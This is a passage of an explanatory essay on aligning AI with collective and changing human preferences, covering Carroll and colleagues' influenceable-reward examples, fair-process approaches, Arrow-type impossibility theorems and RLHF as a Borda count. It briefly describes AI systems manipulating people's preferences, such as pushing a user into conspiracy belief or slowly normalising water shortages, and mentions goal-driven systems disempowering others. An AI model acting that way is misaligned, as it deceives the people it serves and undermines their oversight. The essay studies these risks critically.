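People's preferences also change over time, so a definition has to specify which moment's preferences count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. The problem is harder when the assistant can affect what Alice wants. If its goal is her future satisfaction, it may do better by soothing her worries about her health than by improving her diet.

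Carroll and colleagues model this by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the AI's actions change which state the person is in. In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Ordinary Bob scores each round of being left alone at 10 and each round of conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing conspiracy theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next round, when he scores seeing more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI then leaves him alone, he returns to his ordinary self.

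Over ten rounds, starting with ordinary Bob, the totals come out as follows:

| Whose scores count | Always leave him alone | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is in each round | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction in each round will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 100 once and then gains 100 in every later round. Three rounds are enough for this to produce the higher total, 100 compared with 30 if he doesn't change. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases where a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If long-run average satisfaction after the change can be higher than anything achievable without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always bring the change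 about. Making systems short-sighted doesn't reliably help, since clickbait is rewarded immediately and does its damage later.

Relying on Bob's original preferences gives what most people would consider the right answer, but the same rule fails in a case Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate it once he became one. A system that follows his original preference pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

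Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but she is glad of the nudging once she has some energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, so any formula that uses only the scores and protects Bob from the conspiracies must also stop the trainer from nudging Diana. People may disagree about whether that respects her or neglects her, and they can't settle it from the scores.

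Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. Under their most cautious rule, the AI may take an action only if the person would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing, in every state of mind they could reach. In Bob's case, the AI therefore does nothing. They place coherent extrapolated volition among the rules that give one set of preferences authority over the others, and Derek's case shows that serving those preferences can still move a person away from them. These toy examples use invented numbers, so they can show that a rule can fail but not how often it would fail with real people.

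More recent papers extend the worry from individuals to society. Großmann uses the term *performative target shift* for cases where a system's actions change the preferences and values by which people later judge it. He suggests, without measuring the effect, that living with AI may gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through interaction, so testing whether a system gives people what they say they want can't show whether it respects their choices or has shaped them.

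The reservoir system itself might be the reason the townspeople learned to want 6 units. If it were rewarded for fewer complaints, it could cut their supply so slowly that each year's shortage felt normal.

### What a guarantee would have to establish

To guarantee that an AI serves people's present preferences, we would first have to fix whose preferences count, on what date, and how to combine them. We would then have to show that no other policy satisfies the combined preferences better, or better by more than a stated amount. Such a conditional guarantee makes sense, and people could at least partly check whether it was met. For example, the valley's residents could vote on a water plan before the dry season and compare the actual releases with it afterwards. Asking them in the autumn whether they are satisfied is a worse test, because the system has had all summer to change their preferences.

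To guarantee that an AI follows coherent extrapolated volition, one would have to show that its model of people's reflection is accurate, that the result doesn't depend on accidents such as the order in which people consider arguments, and that the AI acts only on the agreement it finds. Engineers might one day prove that a program meets the third condition. The model's accuracy is harder to establish because the better-informed people whose wishes it predicts will never exist. Carroll and colleagues point out that the philosopher Roderick Firth thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

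Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But he expects that even a good future would contain something that would horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans in 1800. The judge might therefore say no only because the future was unfamiliar, and a yes would show that one broad-minded person could live with it.

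Short extrapolations are easier to check. If the system predicts that 80% of the townspeople would back the river once they had seen the fish counts, the valley can show the counts to 200 randomly chosen residents and ask them. If the prediction is right, 95 out of 100 such surveys should give a result within about 6 percentage points of 80%. Someone other than the system should present the fish counts, because the system could make its prediction come true by persuading people.

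## Collective goals as the outcome of a fair process

Residents who will never agree on what the river is worth might still agree on how to decide. A system could therefore also be called aligned with collective goals if it follows principles that people with different values could accept, or that a fair procedure produced. Gabriel made an influential case for this view in 2020. He starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's observation that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument are unlikely to make them all agree. Even someone who had discovered the true morality couldn't convince everyone else of it, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on them. Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people can regard as fair even while they disagree about morality.

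### Three routes to fair principles

One approach is to find principles that people already share, perhaps for different reasons. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. A doctor and a priest might both insist that the town gets its drinking water, the doctor because thirst causes disease and the priest because life is sacred. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But he thinks the widely supported rights against being harmed settle few questions, while rights to receive things, such as food or health care, settle more but have less support.

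Published codes of AI ethics show how limited such agreement can be. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 codes, which found that they converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed substantially on what those principles meant, whom they applied to and how to put them into practice. Companies had written the largest share, and too few codes came from Africa, South and Central America or Central Asia. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus might be premature.

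The second route is to work out what people would choose if they could not favour themselves. Rawls imagined them choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. He suggests, more tentatively, that they would also want human control and priority for the worst off. Under a strong version of that priority, an AI would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned.

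Researchers have since tested part of this guess. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023) reports five experiments, with about 2,500 participants, in which people chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help members of a group. Those who didn't know whether they would be well or badly placed in the group were more likely than those who did to tell the assistant to help the worst off. As one of the researchers told Nautilus, this matches what Rawls expected. But the experiments hid only people's place in a small group, not their moral beliefs, which Rawls's veil would also have hidden.

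There is also a difference between what people would agree to behind a veil of ignorance and what they have agreed to. A farmer who learns that he would have accepted less water if he hadn't known he was a farmer may still object to getting less, because he does know.

Gabriel's third route combines the views of actual people. A system could continually add up everyone's preferences, but this faces the aggregation problem that Arrow's theorem describes. Gabriel finds more promise in having people discuss and vote on the principles themselves. They could delegate low-level rules and reserve the stronger forms of endorsement for a "constitution" that fixes the system's fundamental goals. Voting can also make principles legitimate, because people have actually endorsed them.

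Gabriel suggests combining the routes. Ideally, the resulting process would give nobody an arbitrary advantage, include everyone willing to cooperate, and produce detailed principles that leave few gaps and that people still support after seeing them in use.

### Justifying a system to the people it affects

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, turn the search for fair principles into an argument about what alignment is. It runs roughly as follows:

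1. AI systems affect people besides their users and developers, and somebody must be able to justify the systems' operation to all of them.
2. In a pluralistic society these people hold different beliefs about value, so a justification that appeals to only one set of beliefs will fail for many of them.
3. The usual targets don't meet this standard. Following human intentions, or being "helpful, honest and harmless", also gives a system too little guidance when it works in many settings and affects several parties.
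4. Principles that come from a fair process can be justified publicly, and they can be complete enough to guide a system in different contexts.
5. Such principles are therefore the right target for alignment.

In the reservoir example, the system can't work out from "harmless" alone whether ruining a crop is worse than killing the fish. The company's intentions do settle this, but the owner's wishes are a poor justification to offer a fisher. Gabriel and Keeling also claim that their account identifies kinds of misalignment that researchers have tended to overlook. One example might be the system that served the company perfectly but left the town without water, since nobody could justify it to the town.

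The first premise is hard to deny for a reservoir, though it matters less for a spelling checker. The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which is also the easiest to doubt. A fair process can produce principles as vague as any company's, especially if the participants had to keep them vague to reach agreement. People who lose a fair vote may also accept the result but still reject the principle that won.

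Another question is whether a fair process must consult the people affected. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that justification required actual discussion with them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) contrasts this with a "soft" version, in which a system works out in advance what objections they would raise. That would take much less effort, but the same paper reports that current simulations by language models fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions, so for now they are a poor substitute for consulting real people.

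A single round of discussion may not be enough either. McKinlay and colleagues (2026) define alignment as a continuing process rather than a fixed property. On that definition, nobody could certify the reservoir system as aligned and then stop reviewing it. At most, someone could guarantee that people in the valley will keep reviewing their principles and that the system can be corrected after each review.

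### What companies and researchers have tried

Some practical attempts build on constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and use a "teacher" model to evaluate another model's answers against them during training. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the list in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative.

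Participants used Polis, an online platform where people propose short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The voting revealed two groups with different opinions, although most statements had wide support. To favour statements that both groups liked, the organisers scored each one by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 90% of a group of 900 people and 40% of a group of 100 support one statement, while 70% of each group support another. The first has more supporters, 850 against 700, but the second scores higher, 0.49 against 0.36. The score gives the smaller group some protection, and choosing it was a decision about fairness.

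About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Researchers trained one model on each, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two performed about equally well in language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The organisers had removed duplicates and statements they considered irrelevant or unworkable, and had reworded the rest for training, so the public did not have final control over the text. The public's model was an experiment and did not replace the Claude that customers used. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

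The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is a tool for reaching agreement. People in small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements for the group, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used the predicted rankings to choose one. Members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. Over 5,000 people took part across the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. An online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample produced similar results.

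A preference of 56% is a modest lead. The machine also did not check whether opinions were factually correct, so a group could agree on something false. Participants never argued with one another directly, which seems fairly far from what Habermas had in mind. The experiment was not meant to set rules for a deployed model, so no deployed model changed.

In 2023 OpenAI funded teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. According to *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, most of the teams set out to produce general principles for AI to follow, although it is often unclear whether a system is upholding a principle or what it should do when two conflict. In 2025 the company surveyed more than 1,000 people from several countries, who ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, a public document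 on how its models should behave, and reported that people largely agreed with it. It revised the document in response to some of the disagreements but deferred or rejected other changes, so the public's role was advisory. Revising the document changes only what OpenAI wants its models to do. Someone would have to compare the models' answers before and after the revision to know whether the models changed.

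Asking people for their reasons may produce better principles than asking only for their choices. Duke University's *Duke Researcher Advances New Approaches to Making AI Safer and More Accountable* describes user studies in which people rated constitutions based on such reasons as more ethical, coherent and representative of public concerns than ones based on preference data alone. But people who approve of a constitution may still dislike how a model trained on it behaves.

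### Fair procedures with bad results

Suppose the valley picks 20 of its residents by lottery to write the reservoir's principles. Each of the 2,000 townspeople and 60 fishers has the same chance of being picked, which is about as fair as a draw can be. Yet the panel has a 55% chance of including no fishers. Reserving seats for fishers would fix this, but someone would first have to notice that they have the most to lose.

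A panel that includes everyone can still be wrong. Gabriel points out that people in the past accepted serious injustices and that we may be making similar errors, so he warns against tying AI too closely to present morality. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* mentions the philosopher Allen Buchanan's suggestion that some institutions and practices could make such errors less likely. In the valley, a free press that reports on the fish might be one such institution, though errors would still be possible.

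One could require good outcomes as well as fair procedures. In a 2022 essay, Gabriel argues that when AI systems operate in settings where norms of justice apply, they must support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. But whoever checks the outcomes needs a standard to judge them by. If they can use that standard to overrule a vote on principles, the vote is no longer what makes the principles right, and people must again argue about which values to adopt.

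In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Baum and Steingrüber distinguish two defenses of a democratic procedure, that it leads to better results and that it makes decisions legitimate whatever the results. They conclude that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people assume, and that handing the decision entirely to experts doesn't work either. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) apply a similar test to crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI. They find that none gives enough reason to think a model's answers on morally controversial questions are correct, or enough political legitimacy to make up for that doubt.

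### Whether people can agree on a procedure

Großmann accepts that aligning AI with the results of a fair process is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values. But he objects that this only moves the problem, because people now have to define a fair process.

The valley's residents could disagree about that. With one vote per person, the town outvotes the fishers by 2,000 to 60. With one seat each for the town, the fishers and the company, the company decides whenever the other two disagree. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* offers another standard. It draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two claimants want something that can't be divided and one claim is three times as strong, a lottery could give the stronger claim a 75% chance. A majority vote would ignore the strength of the claims,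 and a rule of always helping the worst off wouldn't use a lottery. *Justice After Identity* (2026) raises the same difficulty for AI constitutions, which could follow average opinion, experts, democratic consensus, fundamental rights or the interests of the most vulnerable.

The usual reply is that people agree on procedures more easily than on values. People who can't agree on taxes or religion still accept elections, many of them even after losing. That is an advantage over trying to settle the underlying questions, and it doesn't require proof that elections are the fairest possible method.

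But the reply works best when people don't know which side a procedure will favour, or when it will settle many different questions and everyone can expect to win some of them. Neither is true of the reservoir. The fishers know they are outnumbered and would lose every vote on the river under one person, one vote, so for them choosing the procedure amounts to choosing the result. They might accept majority rule if the valley first guaranteed the river a minimum flow, but the residents would then still have to agree on a value, even if that is much less to agree on than a complete plan for the water.

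So Großmann is right that the problem moves, but it can also shrink, by an amount that depends on the people and the decision. One can at least ask the losers whether they accept the procedure. If they do, their acceptance can be a stated assumption of the guarantee. Counting the votes more carefully won't make them accept the procedure if they don't already.

### Following the procedure and obeying its result

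An auditor can use ordinary methods to confirm that the lottery was random, that every vote was counted and that every statement above the threshold went into the constitution. With good records and honest officials, the valley could come close to guaranteeing that the procedure was followed, but this would not show that the reservoir system will do what the constitution requires.

Part of the difficulty is that principles need interpreting. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that when people compare answers to produce training data, the principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of cases. Suppose the valley's constitution requires the system to "protect the river" and "support local jobs". In a dry week the system must choose between them, and the residents approved a principle that supports each choice. They could add a rule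 for that conflict, but they can't foresee every conflict. A system that always chose farm jobs over the river could decide by itself the question that the vote was supposed to settle, without ever breaking a principle as written.

Razeghi also shows how an audit can miss such choices. An auditor might give the system 500 water plans written by engineers and find that it rejects every plan that would dry up the river. But in use, the system writes its own plans, which may differ from anything in the test. It might propose a series of small reductions, each defensible on its own, that together kill the fish. To catch this, the auditor would have to examine the plans the system produces while running the reservoir.

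## Whether conflicting preferences can be combined into one goal

A vote among three options may not produce a result for an AI system to carry out. Suppose farmers, townspeople and fishers each hold a third of the votes in a valley and have to decide whether to irrigate the fields with some spare water, store it, or release it into the river.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
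|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | irrigate | store | release |
| Town | store | release | irrigate |
| Fishers | release | irrigate | store |

Farmers and fishers prefer irrigating to storing. Farmers and the town prefer storing to releasing. The town and the fishers prefer releasing to irrigating. Each option therefore loses to another by two to one, a pattern known as a majority cycle. The majority's preferences are inconsistent even though each group's ranking is consistent. No reward function can represent the majority's view, because it would have to score irrigating above storing, storing above releasing, and releasing above irrigating.

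Voting on two options at a time only hides the problem, because whoever sets the order of the votes can pick the outcome. If the valley first chooses between irrigating and storing and then puts the winner against releasing, releasing wins. If it starts with storing and releasing, irrigating wins, and if it starts with releasing and irrigating, storing wins. Cycles are not inevitable, though. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, about 6%, would produce a cycle.

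### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that replacing majority voting with something cleverer doesn't remove the difficulty. He considered rules that combine people's rankings into one collective ranking, and he wanted such a rule to meet five conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out:

- *Unrestricted domain:* the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
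- *Social ordering:* the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto:* if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no one person whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

With three or more options and any finite group of at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second, as the reservoir example shows. The Borda count always produces a ranking but fails the fourth. With three options, it gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Suppose a water board has three farmers, who rank irrigate, store, release, and two townspeople, who rank store, release, irrigate. Storing wins by 7 points to irrigating's 6.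 If the townspeople change their ranking to store, irrigate, release, irrigating wins by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether irrigating is better than storing. An and Du report in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that training on human feedback can amount to a Borda count even when its designers did not mean to choose a voting rule.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem covers rules that pick only a winner. The problem therefore remains even if an AI system only has to choose an action, not produce a whole ranking.

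Preferences can still be combined in some cases despite Arrow's theorem. Majority voting works when there are only two options. With three, every rule fails for some possible set of rankings, but perhaps not for the rankings people actually have. For example, if the farmers came to prefer storing to irrigating, storing would beat both other plans by two to one, ending the cycle.

### Reasons to misreport

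Arrow took people's rankings as given. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related result about whether people have reason to report their rankings truthfully. If a rule picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, and at least three options can win, then either one person always decides the outcome or someone can sometimes get a better result by lying about their ranking.

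The farmers can gain by voting dishonestly if the valley first votes on irrigating against storing and then puts the winner against releasing. If everyone votes honestly, irrigating wins the first vote but loses the second, so the farmers get their last choice. If they pretend to prefer storing in the first vote, storing wins and then beats releasing, so they get their second choice. Gibbard also showed that letting people grade the options instead of ranking them doesn't solve the problem, because the best ballot can still depend on how others vote.

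The theorem doesn't show how often lying helps a voter or how many people would try it. To benefit from lying, the farmers had to know how both other groups would vote. But unless people have a reason to be honest, a developer who guarantees that a system serves their preferences is guaranteeing only that it serves the preferences they report.

### Whether this makes alignment impossible

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating the people who compare a chatbot's answers as voters. He concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI democratically, even if these people represent the chatbot's users perfectly. More precisely, many rules are available, but each fails at least one of Arrow's conditions, and developers have to choose among them. Two companies that choose different rules could collect identical opinions and train models that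 behave differently. Mishra therefore wants developers to publish their voting rules, which he says OpenAI had not done.

His stronger conclusion, that aligning an AI with everyone through RLHF is impossible, comes from a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen. It shows that no rule can handle any set of preferences, reject an option whenever everyone prefers some other one, and let at least two people each decide a private matter. In Sen's example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine enjoy it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, and has the same right as the prude to decide about his own reading. The prude's right rules out his reading the book, since he prefers that nobody does. The libertine's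 right rules out nobody reading it, since he would rather read it himself. The only outcome left is that the libertine reads it, which the rule must also reject because both men would prefer that the prude did.

Mishra's example doesn't produce this contradiction. Two raters rank three possible outputs on whether a political party is fascist: "fascist", "not fascist" and "complicated". From best to worst, the first rater's order is "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the second's is "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". Mishra lets individual preferences decide two of the comparisons, so "complicated" beats "fascist" and "not fascist" beats "complicated". "Not fascist" therefore wins, and because it is the second rater's favourite, no other output is better for both raters.

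Sen's theorem is still sound, but it shows only that some sets of preferences produce such conflicts. It doesn't prove Mishra's claim that any system trained with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The two readers also had to share one outcome, whereas a chatbot can answer each user differently.

Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Impossible*, argue for impossibility in another way. They suppose that each cultural group sorts the possible actions in a situation into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A policy is universally aligned only if every action it might take is acceptable to every group. They make three assumptions:

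1. Each group's judgments are internally consistent.
2. In at least one situation, two groups disagree about whether some action is acceptable.
3. The system must do something that at least one group accepts, so it can't succeed merely by refusing to act.

Habib and colleagues conclude that no policy can satisfy all the groups, but their second assumption is too weak to support this. If farmers accept irrigating and fishers don't, the groups disagree, but both might accept storing the water, so a system that always stored it would satisfy everyone. The conclusion follows if, in some situation, no action is acceptable to everyone. They seem to have this in mind, since they describe the groups' requirements as disjoint, but then the proof does little more than restate the assumption. They do not measure how often such situations arise, which is the more interesting question.

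They also consider groups whose approval comes in degrees. Suppose each group scores its favourite action at 1 and every other action at ε, and is satisfied if its average score is at least τ. A policy that chooses equally often among the favourites of *N* groups gives each group an average of

1/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)ε,

which is below τ if *N* > (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). With ε at 0.1 and τ at 0.4, three groups each get exactly 0.4, but four groups each get only 0.325, and the policy fails them all. Habib and colleagues derive the equal split from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns misreporting and doesn't require it. A policy that always followed one group's favourite would at least satisfy that group. The calculation also assumes that no compromise is available. If the valley could divide the water in a way that every group scored at 0.6, that plan would satisfy any number of groups.

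### When principles conflict

Cycles can arise even without any disagreement between people. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, set Arrow's theorem aside because its constraints, such as having no way to compare different people's preferences, may not apply to AI. He relied instead on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. His argument runs roughly as follows:

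1. A utility function, or an equivalent such as a reward function, puts all outcomes in a single ranking.
2. Theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius show that any such ranking of populations violates at least one strong moral intuition.
3. Learning the ranking from people or finding a compromise formula doesn't help, because the result is still a single ranking.
4. People don't agree on which intuition to give up, so it would be irresponsible to build that choice into a system that makes high-stakes decisions about people's lives.
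5. Such a system should therefore have explicit uncertainty about which outcomes are better, not one fixed utility function.

The second premise rests on cycles much like the valley's. One of Arrhenius's theorems compares populations such as these, where any welfare above zero means a life worth living:

- *A*: 1,000 people at welfare 100
- *B*: those 1,000 people at 101, plus a million others at 1
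- *C*: 1,001,000 people at 2
- *D*: 1,001,000 people at 3

*B* seems no worse than *A*, because the original people gain and the others have lives worth living. *C* seems at least as good as *B*, because a million people gain and the inequality disappears. If a million isn't enough to outweigh what the first thousand lose, one can pick a larger number. *D* is better than *C*, because everyone is better off. So *D* is better than *A*. But many people also believe that some population with excellent lives, say *A*, is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, such as *D*.

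Some philosophers accept that *D* is better, which removes the contradiction. Eckersley answers them with his fourth premise, so the argument depends less on the mathematics than on whether developers may take sides on a disputed moral question. It is also unclear how many systems face this problem. The reservoir system, for example, rarely affects how many people will exist. Eckersley replies that systems that allocate medical care already affect how long people live and how many children they have. He expects similar conflicts between other values, such as freedom and fairness, which seems plausible, but he doesn't prove it.

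Eckersley's proposal takes two forms. In one, the system leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that to escape a cycle, the system must leave at least two of the cycle's pairs unranked. For example, a system that ranks irrigating above storing and storing above releasing must also rank irrigating above releasing, so it can't leave only that third pair unranked.

In the other form, the system assigns probabilities to different rankings. Every ranking contradicts at least one step of a cycle, so in a cycle of *n* steps, the probabilities of contradicting each step add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/*n* or more. In the valley, the system must give at least one of the three majority preferences at least a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

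None of this determines where to set the gates. One suggestion from Eckersley is that the system take the action most likely to be best if it leads by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. If the system gives each group's ranking a probability of one third, all three plans are equally likely to be best, so it asks the valley, where majority preferences still form a cycle. If it instead scored each plan under every ranking and averaged the scores, it would again have a single utility function, which Eckersley wanted to avoid.

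Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems with goals that are certain and open-ended will nearly always try to disempower others, whereas systems with uncertain goals will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of goals.

### What it costs to avoid the theorems

Dropping one of a theorem's conditions can make a collective goal possible again, but doing so has drawbacks. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that Arrow's result applies when a rule uses only people's rankings, with no way to compare one person's welfare with another's. Suppose the valley also asks each group to score the plans from 0 to 10.

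| Group | Irrigate | Store | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Town | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Fishers | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | 14 | 16 | 15 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now storing wins. The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up scores in this way in 1955. Suppose each person chooses among gambles by maximising the expected value of a utility function, and so does the collective. Suppose also that the collective is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Then the collective's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

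*U*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + a constant.

Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but others have since proved the theorem in several ways. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that alignment researchers who favour aggregating preferences often cite the theorem.

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and they can change which option wins. If the fishers' scores count double, releasing wins with 25 points, and if the farmers' scores count double, irrigating wins with 24. Equal weights aren't necessarily neutral, because a person's utility has no natural unit, and doubling all the numbers wouldn't change any of that person's choices. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that the theorem can't guarantee equal weights unless the scale means something. *Quantifying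 Inefficiency* (2024) cites Arrow's view that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning". That seems too strong, since nearly anyone would agree that going without drinking water is worse for the town than a slightly smaller harvest is for the farm. When the losses are closer, though, people may have no agreed way to compare them.

Harsanyi's theorem also fails if people assign different probabilities to the same events, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. Farmers who expect rain and fishers who expect drought might both welcome the same gamble on the weather, although it can't turn out well for both. People can also exaggerate their preferences. If the fishers gave irrigating 9 points instead of 4, it would win with 19, and they would avoid their last choice.

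Another solution is to restrict which preferences the rule has to handle. Suppose the valley only has to decide how many units a week to release into the river. Each person has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the farmers want 5 units, the town 20 and the fishers 40, the middle figure of 20 beats any other amount in a majority vote. The fishers would gain nothing by claiming to want 90, because the middle figure would still be 20.

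The three original plans don't fit this pattern, because whichever one is placed in the middle, some group ranks it last. Morreau makes the same point about majority cycles in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (2025). A guarantee based on single-peaked preferences therefore fails if people's preferences turn out not to be single-peaked. It also generally fails when people care about two things, such as how much water the river gets and when. Another approach assumes a statistical model of how people's rankings arise, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) reports that this avoids many of the impossibilities.

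The residents could instead draw one person at random and follow that person's first choice. This treats everyone equally and gives nobody a reason to lie. But it can impose a plan that nearly everyone hates. And if a fourth plan offered a compromise that every group scored at 9, the lottery would never choose it, because it would be nobody's favourite. Holding a new draw each week would let different groups get their way in different weeks, but the fish might die in the first week that the chosen plan didn't protect the river.

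A developer can also give different groups different policies, as Mishra and Habib et al. both recommend. This works well for private matters. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants their smartphone to block it. Averaging everyone's views would override that person's choice. But the valley has only one reservoir, so a separate system for the farmers would still draw on the same water. Someone would also have to decide who belongs to which group, and members of the same group may disagree.

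### Who chooses the rule

Großmann's objection that a fair process only moves the problem also applies to combining preferences. Baum and Slavkovik argue that somebody must still make moral decisions about whose preferences count, how to measure them and which procedure to use. Seth Baum (2020) had already argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that such proposals face difficult questions about how to define society.

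The valley's cycle depends on such a decision, because it arises only if each group gets a third of the votes. With one vote per resident, the town's ranking wins and there is no cycle. Baum and Slavkovik doubt that it is always right to ignore who people are, as this seemingly neutral rule does, because a person's identity can matter morally.

Baum and Slavkovik present this partly as a disagreement with *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than that suggests. Social choice theory can show which conditions each rule violates, though not which ones the valley should give up. Baum and Slavkovik would keep aggregation, but they want its assumptions stated openly so that people can examine and revise them.

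Even though the theorems show that no rule meets every condition on a list, a community may still find a rule acceptable, and a system may be able to follow it. Suppose the valley agrees to supply the town's drinking water first, then choose the plan with the highest total score, with equal weights for the three groups and a coin toss for ties. This rule gives an answer for any set of scores, and an engineer can check whether the system followed it. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule based on rankings can meet all five conditions whatever people want, but it doesn't rule out a conditional guarantee that a system serves the goal produced by the valley's rule. The farmers might still object that the valley chose the wrong weights, and no proof about the system would settle that objection.

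## What training on human feedback combines, and how much is lost

The valley chose its rule openly. In RLHF, the training formulas determine which voting rule combines people's preferences, usually without developers having chosen one.

### From comparisons to a policy

Developers usually fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer *y* a reward *r*(*y*) and assumes that people prefer *y* to another answer *z* with probability

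*P*(*y* beats *z*) = σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)).

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95%. Developers choose the rewards that make the observed choices most probable, which amounts to minimising

Σ ln(1 + exp(−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser))))

over all the comparisons. They then train the chatbot's policy π to maximise

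average reward − λ · KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the starting model, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from it. The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward. If training finds the best policy, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/λ).

A small λ therefore magnifies small differences in reward. If an answer's reward is 0.3 higher than its rival's, training multiplies its odds against that rival by 1.35 when λ is 1 and by 20 when λ is 0.1.

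The formulas use the same *r* for everybody. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats disagreement as noise around a shared judgment, even when people disagree because they have different values.

### A Borda count in disguise

An answer's Borda score is the share of people who prefer it to another answer drawn at random. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that, under ideal conditions, the fitted reward ranks answers by this score. The conditions are that developers know exactly what share of people prefers each answer to each other one, and that they can give every answer any reward they like. If all pairs count equally, the proof goes as follows:

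1. Raising *r*(*y*) slightly changes the average loss in proportion to the sum, over all other answers *z*, of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) minus the actual share of people who prefer *y* to *z*.
2. At the best fit this sum is zero, so the average win rate that the model predicts for *y* equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score.
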